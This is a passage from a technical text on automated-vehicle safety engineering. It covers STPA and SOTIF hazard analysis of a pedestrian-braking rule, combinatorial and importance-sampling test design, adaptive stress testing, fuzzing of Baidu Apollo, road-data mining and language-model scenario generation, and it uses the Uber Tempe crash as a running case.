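ISO 21448 covers part of that gap by having analysts examine what happens when the function works as specified. They first describe hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case "the car does not slow for a person who is entering its path". They then judge how severe the result could be and whether anyone could prevent it. If the behaviour could cause injury and people could not easily avoid it, the analysts work backwards from the brakes to the sensors. At each stage they look for an insufficiency that could produce the behaviour, and then for the triggering conditions that would activate it.

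| Stage | Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera cannot see past large objects | A person walks out from behind a parked van |
| Classification | The training data has few people with bulky objects | A person pushes a bicycle or a pram |
| Scene understanding | The software finds crosswalks by their paint | Snow covers the markings |
| Prediction | Only people at crosswalks can have the goal of crossing | A person crosses midblock |
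| Planning | The rule does not cover a person who stops halfway | A pedestrian pauses at the centre line |
| Braking | The planner assumes dry-road grip | Wet leaves cover the surface |

The team estimates how likely each combination is and compares the risk with the acceptance criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the team changes the design or restricts the ODD, then repeats the analysis. The estimates depend on how long a failure lasts. Missing a pedestrian in one camera frame does no harm if the detector finds them in the next, but during a second of missed frames at 30 mph the vehicle travels more than 13 m, leaving that much less room to stop.

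This search depends on somebody proposing the insufficiencies. A team that regards crossing midblock as the pedestrian's mistake may never write the fourth row.

### Four ways a braking command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) relies less on analysts knowing the weak points in advance. It developed from engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in which every component behaved as designed but the components interacted unsafely. The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps. The analysts first name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and which information comes back. Next they identify the unsafe control actions, and finally they look for the causes of each.

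In the crosswalk example, the losses are injury to people outside the vehicle and to people inside it. Two hazards are enough here. In H-1, the vehicle is on course to hit a person. In H-2, the vehicle slows or stops where other traffic may hit it. The controller is the planner, and the control action is its command to brake.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller can withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too short or too long a time. The handbook describes these categories as provably complete, although an action with a strength or direction, such as braking, must also be checked for being too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. Every entry has to state the context that makes the action unsafe, because the same braking command can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another.

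| Type | The planner's braking command is unsafe when… | Case missing from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | it does not brake while a person is crossing midblock (H-1) | Any crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Withheld | it does not brake while a person pushing a bicycle is crossing (H-1) | People the software does not label "pedestrian" |
| Withheld | it does not brake while a person is stepping off the kerb (H-1) | People about to enter the crosswalk |
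| Given | it brakes hard while the road ahead is clear and a lorry follows closely (H-2) | When not to yield |
| Given | it brakes to a stop while the vehicle is on railway tracks just before a crosswalk (H-2) | Where to wait |
| Given, too weak | it brakes at dry-road strength while the road is wet and a person is crossing (H-1) | How hard to brake |
| Mistimed | it starts to brake when the person is already in the lane and the car can no longer stop (H-1) | When yielding begins |
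| Stopped too soon | it releases the brakes while a second person is still crossing behind the first (H-1) | When yielding ends |
| Continued too long | it holds the vehicle in a fast lane after everyone has crossed (H-2) | When to move off |

The contexts describe actual conditions. The handbook warns against entries such as "when the controller incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because a mistaken belief is a cause and belongs in the last step. In the Tempe crash, the unsafe action was failing to brake while a person was walking into the lane. One explanation is that the software treated the person as a stationary object, but an analyst who started from that error would find no other causes.

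STPA assumes the worst case, so an existing safeguard does not remove an entry from the table. In Uber's case, the entry for the software failing to brake stays even though the operator could brake instead, because the operator may be looking at a phone.

The analysts reverse the wording of each entry to get a constraint, such as "the planner must brake while a person is crossing midblock". They then ask why the planner might violate it. The control rule may be inadequate, the planner may have failed, another controller may have sent an unsafe command, or the planner's model of its surroundings may be wrong. The model can be wrong because information is missing, late or false, or because the planner misinterprets or doesn't use correct information. In Tempe, for example, the sensors supplied Herzberg's successive positions, but the software discarded them.

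### The rule, rewritten

The three analyses turn one line into a longer rule:

1. Treat as a pedestrian every person on foot, in a wheelchair or pushing something, and every unrecognised object that could be a person.
2. Predict where each pedestrian will go from their movement so far, anywhere on the road, and keep that record if their label changes.
3. If a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, or could enter it under the recorded assumptions, slow down early enough to stop short on the grip available.
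4. At a crosswalk, whether the camera sees its markings or the map contains it, also yield to people waiting at the kerb.
5. Where something hides the roadside, choose a speed that allows for a person walking out.
6. Wait until every pedestrian has left the path and nobody else is entering it, then move off.
7. If a collision is unavoidable, brake as hard as the grip allows.
8. Put this rule above comfort, punctuality and lane markings. Never wait for a pedestrian on railway tracks; wait before them.

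Most of the requirement applies everywhere, and only one clause still mentions the crosswalk. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, favours broad requirements like this. Its example, "do not be surprised and do not surprise others", covers far more situations than an order to halt at a stop sign. However, broad requirements are harder to test. Anyone can see whether a car halted at a sign, but whether it slowed "early enough" depends on the recorded assumptions about speed and grip.

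The longer rule needs its own analysis because it introduces new cases. Outside a stadium after a match, people keep entering the path, so the sixth clause could hold the vehicle there for half an hour with an ambulance behind it. The first clause will make the vehicle brake for some large pieces of rubbish. These problems are smaller than the ones the rewrite removed, and the team can decide how to handle them before they occur on the road.

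### How cases multiply

The analysts chose the nine contexts in the STPA table by judgement. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a more systematic method, which forms contexts from every combination of the conditions a controller has to know about. In the paper's train-door example, the train is either stopped or moving, and either at the platform or not aligned with it. The analyst decides for each of the four resulting contexts whether opening the doors is hazardous.

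Road traffic has more conditions. For the crosswalk rule, ten plausible ones are lighting, rainfall, road surface, type of crossing, the person's appearance, the person's movement, whatever blocks the view of them, traffic behind the vehicle, the vehicle's speed and the number of lanes. If each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per simulated run, a single computer would need about two years to test them all, or about eight years if an eleventh condition with four values were added.

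Pairwise covering designs reduce the number of tests by requiring only that every value of each condition appear at least once with every value of every other condition. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary, and practical designs for a problem of this size need a few dozen.

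The method works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. It is not guaranteed to find failures that need three, such as one that occurs only when a person pushes a bicycle across the road midblock in the dark. The ten conditions form 7,680 combinations of three values, and one test covers 120 of them. Thirty tests cover at most 3,600, or 47%, so they are more likely to miss than to trigger a failure that depends on exactly one such combination. Covering every combination of three takes at least 64 tests, and usually many more.

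Pairwise designs also miss failures that depend on the order of events, like the repeated relabelling in Tempe, unless somebody makes the order a condition. They don't cover values between the four chosen ones or conditions that are not on the list.

DGITM describes another way to save effort, which is to test the most severe scenarios in a family and infer that the system can handle the milder ones. That inference is sound for stopping distance, since a car that can stop from 40 mph can stop from 30 on the same road. It is much weaker for learned perception. Bright yellow clothing makes a person easier for humans to see, but the early perception system in Koopman's example had trouble detecting people wearing it.

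### What comparisons of the methods have found

Few experiments compare these analyses, and their results do not all agree. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) tested STPA against two older methods, fault tree analysis (FTA), which traces an accident back to combinations of causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines the effects of each component failing. Participants using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA and 21% more effective than those using FTA. They also took about 22 minutes longer than those using FMEA and 28 minutes longer than those using FTA. The differences in both effectiveness and time were statistically significant.

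Sulaman, of Lund University, compared FMEA and STPA on the same forward collision avoidance system and found similar results. The two studies are compatible if STPA's advantage depends on the system and who does the analysis. Neither result justifies relying on one method, and a team that can use two should probably choose methods with different starting points, such as one that works forward from components and one that works from commands.

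Because STPA is slow and repetitive, researchers have tried using language models for parts of it, at first in small trials. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes one of these, in which models carried out STPA on automated emergency braking and on an electricity system, with the work divided between model and expert in several ways. It stresses that experts are still necessary, because models produce false and inconsistent statements in fields where their knowledge is weak. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes LASAR, a tool that proposes HARA ratings with reasons. Safety engineers found it useful in a small case study.

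Wu and colleagues ran a far larger test. They collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. Each model saw three solved examples before each case. They tested each model both answering directly and writing out its reasoning first, which made 18 configurations.

The models identified who was at risk well but rated the risk poorly. The best score for assigning the ASIL was 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few hand-written rules based on speed, visibility and the type of road user scored 0.171, beating five of the 18 model configurations. For comparison, two engineers who reviewed the cases agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a third settled the rest.

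Written reasoning made the models more likely to make the most dangerous kind of error, which is to rate an ASIL A, B or C case as QM, meaning that no special safety measures are necessary. They did this in 14.9% of those cases when they answered directly and in 41.0% when they reasoned in writing.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them, but their results support only part of that conclusion. No configuration scored above 0.2 out of 1 for describing the chain of events correctly and tying it to the situation. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. In one case, the models' judge compared an answer with an expert description of a downhill road, although the scenario printed in the paper does not mention a slope. Still, omitted context was one of the two main kinds of error, and context is what an analyst looking for missing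 cases needs most.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) rely on their STPA tool, rather than the model, to make the analysis thorough. For every control action, the tool creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered all eight safety principles for running such a tool, while a weaker pair recovered three.

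Those counts measure volume, and a long table can still lack an important entry. The slots are complete only for the controllers and actions that the model listed in an earlier, free-form step. If it leaves out the remote assistant who can tell a stopped vehicle to proceed, the tool creates no slots for that person's instructions. At present, it is sensible to let a model fill the table and have people check the control structure, add contexts and decide the ratings.

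### Cases that nobody imagines

A sceptic may object that these methods only organise what the analysts already know, and that the fatal cases will be the ones they could not imagine and so did not list.

The objection is weaker for many real failures. Uber already knew about midblock crossings but lacked a step for building this knowledge into the software. The STPA table provides such a step because analysts use it to ask when withholding the brakes would be unsafe. "When a person is in the road" is an obvious answer, and they can reach it without imagining a jaywalker. Structured methods reduce the need for imagination, though analysts still have to think of the contexts.

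Involving more people with different experience also helps identify more cases. In September 2024, DGITM brought French authorities and technical organisations together for a one-day seminar on driving scenarios, and their lists went beyond the published ones. This is good evidence that inviting outsiders helps and that the published lists were incomplete, as the new ones presumably are too. DGITM's earlier guide, *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), recommends combining descriptors to generate scenarios, which software can do automatically, and keeping all of them in the risk analysis even if someone marks them "implausible". This guards against a less noticeable failure, in which an analyst thinks of a case but deletes it because it seems silly.

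No list will cover every situation, so the specification also needs rules that work for cases nobody described. For example, a rule to slow for any unrecognised object that could be a person applies even if nobody predicted the object. The rule does not help when the sensors register no object, as with a hole in the road or a cable hanging across it. It also fails when the software misclassifies an object with high confidence. If a person is labelled as a bicycle, the object counts as recognised and the rule does not apply.

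## Searching for failures in simulation and road data

Hazard analysis lists situations that could be dangerous, but engineers have to run the software to learn what it does in them. Road testing is slow, and it would be unethical to send people across a road in front of a car to see whether it brakes. Developers therefore do most of this testing in simulation. A search program chooses scenarios, runs the driving software in each and records the failures.

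### From a description to a test

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution, and a concrete scenario fixes the value of every parameter.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A person crosses between junctions at night, ahead of the car |
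| Logical | Car speed 25 to 45 mph; walking speed 0.5 to 3 m/s; the person starts 5 m from the car's path when the car is 20 to 100 m away |
| Concrete | Car at 40 mph; person at 1.5 m/s; the person starts when the car is 60 m away |

In the concrete case, the car and the person both reach the crossing point after about 3.3 seconds, so they collide unless the car slows down.

A concrete scenario becomes a test once it has a pass criterion, which testers call an oracle. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) run a similar crossing with Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system. They vary the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The car fails if it comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while still moving.

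For a vehicle cutting in, they use time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current speed. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 m behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. A run fails if the value drops below 0.5 seconds.

Time to collision misses some dangerous situations. If one car follows another 5 m behind, both at 70 mph, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, yet the second car could not stop in time if the first braked hard. The number of failures counted also depends partly on the chosen limit. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² and stops 1 m short of a person standing in its lane reaches a minimum time to collision of about 0.53 seconds, which passes with a limit of 0.5 seconds and fails with a limit of 1 second.

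### Random sampling and importance sampling

The simplest search method is to draw each concrete scenario at random. If the distribution matches real traffic, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the real failure rate in that kind of scenario. Random sampling also does not rely on a theory of where the failures are, so it can find ones that engineers would not have looked for.

Failures are rare, so a batch of test runs can easily miss them. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. Even in a scenario chosen because it is dangerous, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000.

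The share of tests that end in failure is also easy to mistake for a crash rate. If testers draw walking speeds evenly from the range, they get as many runners as slow walkers, so the result measures how much of the range leads to failure, not how often crashes would happen on the road. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the share of the range deliberately, since this needs no data on how often each scenario occurs. It offers a proof that this measure and the crash rate give approximately equivalent results when comparing highly automated vehicles, but the comparison does not reveal either vehicle's crash rate.

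Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it passes. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*), with each *xᵢ* drawn from *q*.

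The ratio *f*/*q* is a weight that makes a failure count for less if the test exaggerated how often its scenario occurs.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out very late in one of every 1,000 crossings, and the car hits 20% of these people and nobody else. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. In 1,000 ordinary random runs, testers would expect 0.2 collisions and would probably see none. If they make half the runs late crossings instead, they will see about 100 collisions. They weight each collision by 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra late crossings, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002. The typical error is about 9.5% of the true rate. Plain random sampling would need roughly 555,000 runs to be as accurate.

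If the car also has an unsuspected flaw that makes it hit one person in every 2,000 ordinary crossings, the true rate rises to about 0.0007. The method is still right on average, but a single test can be badly wrong. Because the test includes only about 500 ordinary crossings, the flaw has a 78% chance of never showing. The testers would then report 0.0002, with a misleadingly small error, when the true rate is three and a half times that. If the flaw shows once, the collision has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 0.0022, about three times the true rate.

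Importance sampling suits a team that already knows roughly where failures occur and wants to estimate their rate. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states that the test distribution must at least cover every region where failures occur, and that good distributions are hard to sample from when there are many parameters.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) applies the method to crash rates by making risky manoeuvres by other drivers more frequent. Each manoeuvre's score is how often drivers make it multiplied by how likely it is to cause a crash. The test then mixes these scores with natural traffic, so ordinary manoeuvres remain possible. But it estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the automated car, which is sensible if the same situations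 are difficult for both. No human driver loses track of a pedestrian in the way Uber's software did, so nothing in a test based on human difficulty would have made it concentrate on that situation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it to find likely near mid-air collisions when testing prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

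The method treats the search as a series of decisions. At each time step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator then advances one step and returns the probability of those disturbances, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one. The algorithm looks for the sequence of disturbances *x*₀, *x*₁, … that ends in failure and has the largest product of probabilities *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*), where *sₜ* is the state of the simulation at time *t*.

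Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, does the searching, guided by a reward:

- log *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*) at every step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- minus the miss distance if the run ends without one

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. Suppose two runs each fail after ten steps. In the first, the pedestrian does something unusual once (probability 0.01) and behaves normally otherwise (0.9 per step), which gives 0.0039. In the second, every step is slightly odd (0.5), which gives 0.0010, so the search ranks the first run higher. Before any run has failed, the miss distance helps by separating near misses from runs where nothing happened.

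The algorithm needs no access to the software's internals. It only has to set the random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random choices, and it can replay any failure by reusing the list of seeds that produced it. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where only one fails. This version is useful for checking whether an update has made anything worse.

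Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The car used a simple driving model that slowed for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. In one of three scenarios, the search found that the car would hit a pedestrian who kept walking, because it reacted too late. The search found this specification gap without anyone having to identify the rule first. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian veered towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in both and say that designers cannot tell from such results what to improve.

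Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran into the same problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, including many cases of a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. They tried two changes to the reward. One counts a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe distances and proper braking. The other gives a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. The car was blameless in the most common kind of collision found with the original reward, but in every collision found with the rule-based reward it had driven improperly at some point, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

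The filter's results depend on how blame is defined. The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety apply to a car's response only once a collision is imminent, so a car that approaches a crowded kerb too fast may be blameless under them. Assigning blame by right of way would be worse, because the filter would then discard every midblock crossing.

The "most likely" failure is also only the most likely under the simulation's model of pedestrians. In Koren and colleagues' tests, simulated pedestrians hold their course on average and ignore traffic. The method doesn't give an overall failure rate, because many individually unlikely paths to failure can together be more probable than the single most likely one.

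### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where testers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs. It picks one, changes it slightly, runs the program on it and records which parts of the code executed. If the changed input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and can change it again later. The fuzzer can therefore work through a long chain of conditions that random inputs would almost never meet together.

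When a fuzzer tests an ADS, each input is a scenario. Many fuzzers decide which scenarios to keep based on danger, either alongside coverage or instead of it. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes two widely used tools. AV-Fuzzer alters scenarios to provoke safety violations, and DriveFuzz adds feedback on how well the car is driving.

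This kind of guidance can greatly increase the number of failures found. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a fuzzer with random testing, giving each the same amount of time. In one type of scenario, the fuzzer found 110 violations and random testing found 7, even though random testing tried more combinations of scenes and actions.

Code coverage suits hand-written planners with many branches. It gives little information about a neural network, which executes practically the same code for every image. It can also mislead on hand-written code, because it shows that an instruction ran but not whether the instruction was a good idea. In Uber's software, the first test in which an object's label changed would have marked the instruction to discard the object's tracking history as covered.

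### SafePlanner and the trouble with counting failures

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) fuzzed the planner of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source system for driving without human supervision. The planner assigns each moment to one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and each scene has its own sequence of steps. The researchers read the code and listed 80 possible transitions between scenes. They tested 30 of these, because most of the others needed map data the simulator lacked or changes to Apollo's settings.

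They combined these transitions with 32 ways a second vehicle could move nearby to get 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates and alters them, then varied the second vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre. It scored each run by the average distance between the vehicles, how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and how far it pointed away from the lane's direction. A run failed if the car collided, stayed still too long, or did not complete its task, such as reaching the destination or making an emergency stop.

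In 20,635 test cases, the tool recorded 520 hazardous behaviours (2.5%). The researchers used the planner's internal messages and the state of the vehicles to group these into 156 distinct cases, then analysed the cases by hand and identified 15 root-cause categories. They say 14 of these were previously unknown.

| Root-cause category | Hazardous behaviours |
|---|---|
| Failed turn at an intersection, without rerouting | 88 |
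| Stuck or colliding while borrowing a neighbouring lane | 68 |
| Pull-over target keeps changing | 65 |
| Emergency stop fails | 54 |
| Failed turn at an intersection after rerouting | 50 |
| Stuck at a stop sign after rerouting | 48 |
| Stuck behind a vehicle | 30 |
| Stuck at a stop sign, without rerouting | 25 |
| Pull-over fails at an intersection | 25 |
| Stuck or colliding while edging round an object | 23 |
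| Collision with a vehicle cutting in | 20 |
| Pull-over fails because of an obstacle | 13 |
| Destination not reached | 6 |
| Stuck at traffic lights while turning left | 3 |
| Collision with a stopped vehicle | 2 |

The rarest category is one of the most serious, but a team that fixed problems in order of frequency would leave it until last. In the case the paper describes, the car reliably detected a stopped vehicle 20 m ahead and needed about 6.5 m to stop. It hit the vehicle because the planner's path optimisation, which favours a comfortable ride, prevented full braking. Uber's limits on hard braking had a similar effect in Tempe.

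A high count can also come from a small difference in distance. Kim and colleagues describe one failed turn after rerouting, from a category with 50 entries. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 m apart, a limit made up of half the width of each 3.5 m lane plus a 0.3 m margin. The measured distance was 3.88 m, 8 cm over the limit, so the car could not change lanes. It gave the driver no explanation and never reached its destination.

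The counts don't measure how often these failures happen on the road, because they depend on how many starting scenarios used each scene and which scenarios the genetic algorithm explored most. Running the tool for twice as long might double the 520 without adding a sixteenth category. The 15 categories are a better measure, although another team might split or merge some of them. Kim and colleagues patched the software for four of the categories and those failures disappeared, which supports their grouping.

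Failure labels also need checking. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) made 1,000 runs with DriveFuzz, and 169 failed. Of the failures, 150 were labelled as red-light violations and 23 as collisions, with some runs in both groups. People who reviewed the failures by hand found 13 with the wrong combination of labels and marked 19 as uncertain.

To see which parts of SafePlanner mattered, Kim and colleagues compared it with three simplified versions of itself in nine-hour runs. The full tool found 10 distinct bugs. Purely random testing found 4, all in the first three hours. Removing either the designed scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced the total to 7. The comparison supports both parts of the design, but the difference between 10 and 7 is small, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Results from such searches vary a lot by chance. Sorokin and colleagues found between 32 and 150 failures in six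 runs of the same search with the same time limit.

When one tool stops finding failures, that is weak evidence that none remain. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) added a second search method to DriveFuzz. On one driving model, DriveFuzz had found 33 failures, and the second method found another 31.

SafePlanner's tests ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decision branches in the code the researchers chose to measure. One untested part was the step in which the car creeps forward before turning right at traffic lights. With the settings used, the car always exceeded the speed above which Apollo skips that step, so more searching with those settings would not have reached it.

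### Mining road data

Road recordings show what people do, including things no test designer thought of. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) explains how TNO, a Dutch research organisation, turns these recordings into tests. Software tags simple events, such as a lane change or hard braking, then looks for combinations that form a scenario. It measures each scenario's parameters and calculates how often the scenario occurs per hour and how the parameter values are distributed. This provides the real-traffic distribution *f* needed for importance sampling.

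The risk from a type of scenario is its frequency multiplied by the probability of a collision and the probability of injury. If a car meets someone crossing midblock once every five hours and has a collision rate of 0.0002 per crossing, it will hit somebody about once in 25,000 hours. For values more extreme than any in the recordings, de Gelder and colleagues fit a curve to the highest recorded values and extend it. This is reasonable for a person who walks slightly faster than anyone recorded, but a curve fitted to walking speeds can't account for a different kind of road user, such as a horse.

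A less obvious weakness of mining road data is that engineers usually search the perception software's output. A search of Uber's data for pedestrians in the road would have missed Herzberg because the software mislabelled her, but a search for any object that moved sideways across a traffic lane would have found her. Queries about movement are therefore safer than queries about labels. Engineers can also rerun old recordings through newer perception software.

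Silent comparison, often called shadow mode, finds cases without a query, so nobody has to have imagined the situation beforehand. While a person drives, the driving software receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, without controlling the car. The car saves the moments when the plan differs from what the driver does, for example when the driver brakes for someone at the kerb and the software's plan was to keep going. A large fleet can collect such moments every day.

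Most differences between what the driver does and what the software would do are harmless, such as when the driver leaves a larger gap or takes a bend faster. Engineers have to filter these out without losing the important ones. No difference appears if the driver and the software both overlook the same pedestrian.

A harder problem is that the driver's action changes what happens next. Once the driver has braked, the recording cannot show whether the software would have braked half a second later. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes more generally that a fixed recording cannot show how a car's own actions affect what it senses afterwards. To find out what the software would have done, engineers have to rebuild the moment in a simulator and give the software control, which can be difficult. *From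 Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry testers found one fuzzing tool promising but hard to adopt, partly because many of their scenarios were recorded logs that they could not freely modify.

### Scenarios from language models and world models

Language models can turn a sentence or a crash report into simulation code in seconds. In *Can AI Generate more Comprehensive Test Scenarios?*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no standard way to measure the quality of the resulting scenarios. Researchers mostly check whether a scenario matches its description and how often it makes a car fail.

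Generated scenarios match their templates fairly well. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) generated scenarios for 20 groups of real failures, and 17 matched completely. Two had a road user moving in the wrong direction, and one had roadworks that should not have been there. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) provides a larger benchmark of 123 descriptions, drawn from US crash data, United Nations regulations and an existing set of simulator tests. It measures how often the generated code compiles, and a person then compares each layer of the scenario with the description.

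A scenario can match its description and still be unrealistic. It can have the right road users in the right places but include a van that turns more sharply than any van could. Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem, since a language model can write a coherent account of a physically impossible movement.

*TrafficAlign* (2026) tested three driving models and reports that its scenarios produced a collision rate up to 10.8% higher than those from ChatScene, an earlier language-model method. Retraining the driving models on the new scenarios reduced their average collision rate by up to 36.1%. This reduction is the more useful result, because impossible scenarios can also cause collisions, but training on them is less likely to make a car safer. Some of the improvement could still come from familiarity with one generator's style, and only tests on scenarios from a different source would rule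 that out.

Hodge and colleagues compared a language-model system with random generation, using a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order. Each method produced 512 scenarios, and the robot tried each one 50 times. It succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts in the random scenarios and less often in the language-model ones. The typical language-model scenario was easier than the typical random one, but the language-model set included more very hard scenarios, which lowered the overall success rate. This mix is more useful for finding failures, and an average difficulty score would not have revealed it.

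*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make simulated road users behave more realistically. Its system finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users from their first intention, through noticing the danger, to the emergency response and the outcome. This should produce more believable crashes, although crash records come mainly from human drivers, whose mistakes differ from those of an ADS.

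World models replace more of the simulator with a neural network trained on driving recordings to generate what the sensors would record next. Zhou and colleagues trace the approach from GAIA-1 in 2023, which produced realistic video from text or sensor data, to 2025 systems such as Genesis, which generates video and matching lidar data. Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several sensors. Such models can produce scenes that would take artists and programmers weeks to build, and engineers don't have to list every object in advance.

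Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a learned simulator may match its recordings well and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. A car that is about to crash has usually left that path, so the simulator's accuracy is least certain where testers need it most. The researchers suggest checking the simulator on data left out of its training, looking at new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Until a simulator passes such checks, a convincing video of a crash is a reason to investigate, and a video in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that the car is safe.

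### Can a search find what its simulator leaves out?

These methods can explore only what the simulator and its parameters can express. SafePlanner's scenarios contained one other vehicle travelling in the same direction and no pedestrians, so no number of test cases would have revealed a problem like the one in Tempe. Adding a pedestrian would not be enough either, because many simple simulators give the planner the true position and type of every object, so a label can never switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle".

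Sorokin and colleagues measured how much such simplifications matter by running 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two driving systems. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner, but nearly all the agreement was on runs that passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios.

By the paper's figures, the simple simulator reproduced 11.3% of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 25.4% for FrenetiX. These figures don't match the paper's statement about which kind of disagreement was more common. If two columns were swapped, the correct values would be 6.5% for Autoware Mini and 9.3% for FrenetiX. Either way, the simple simulators missed about three-quarters or more of the failures.

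In the cut-in scenario, searches that used only the faster, simple simulator ran about 600 tests each but found no failure that recurred in the detailed one. SimFusion predicts whether the two simulators will agree and uses the detailed one when agreement looks doubtful. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, but it still missed some. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and had not been run in the detailed one turned out to be failures.

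The detailed simulator also differs from reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated and physical set-ups and found that critical failures often appeared differently in each. Differences in what the sensors detected mattered more than differences in steering and braking.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in three simulators of equivalent capability. This removes false alarms, which waste engineers' time. It does not address false confidence, which is worse for safety, because software can pass in all three simulators and still fail on the road if they all leave out the same thing.

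Only physical tests can measure false confidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same software through the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, and report every combination of pass and fail. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how a United Nations assessment method combines simulation with physical tests. Simulation covers large numbers of scenarios, while tests on tracks and public roads check the simulation and cover what it cannot represent. They argue that results count as evidence only if the developer has also validated the tools, including the sensor models, scenario database and track equipment.

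Road data can show that the simulator is missing a parameter. For example, after the first recording of an electric scooter on a pavement, engineers can add scooters to the simulator, and the search can then vary their speed and direction thousands of times. But the fleet has to encounter a scooter first, and somebody has to notice it in the data.

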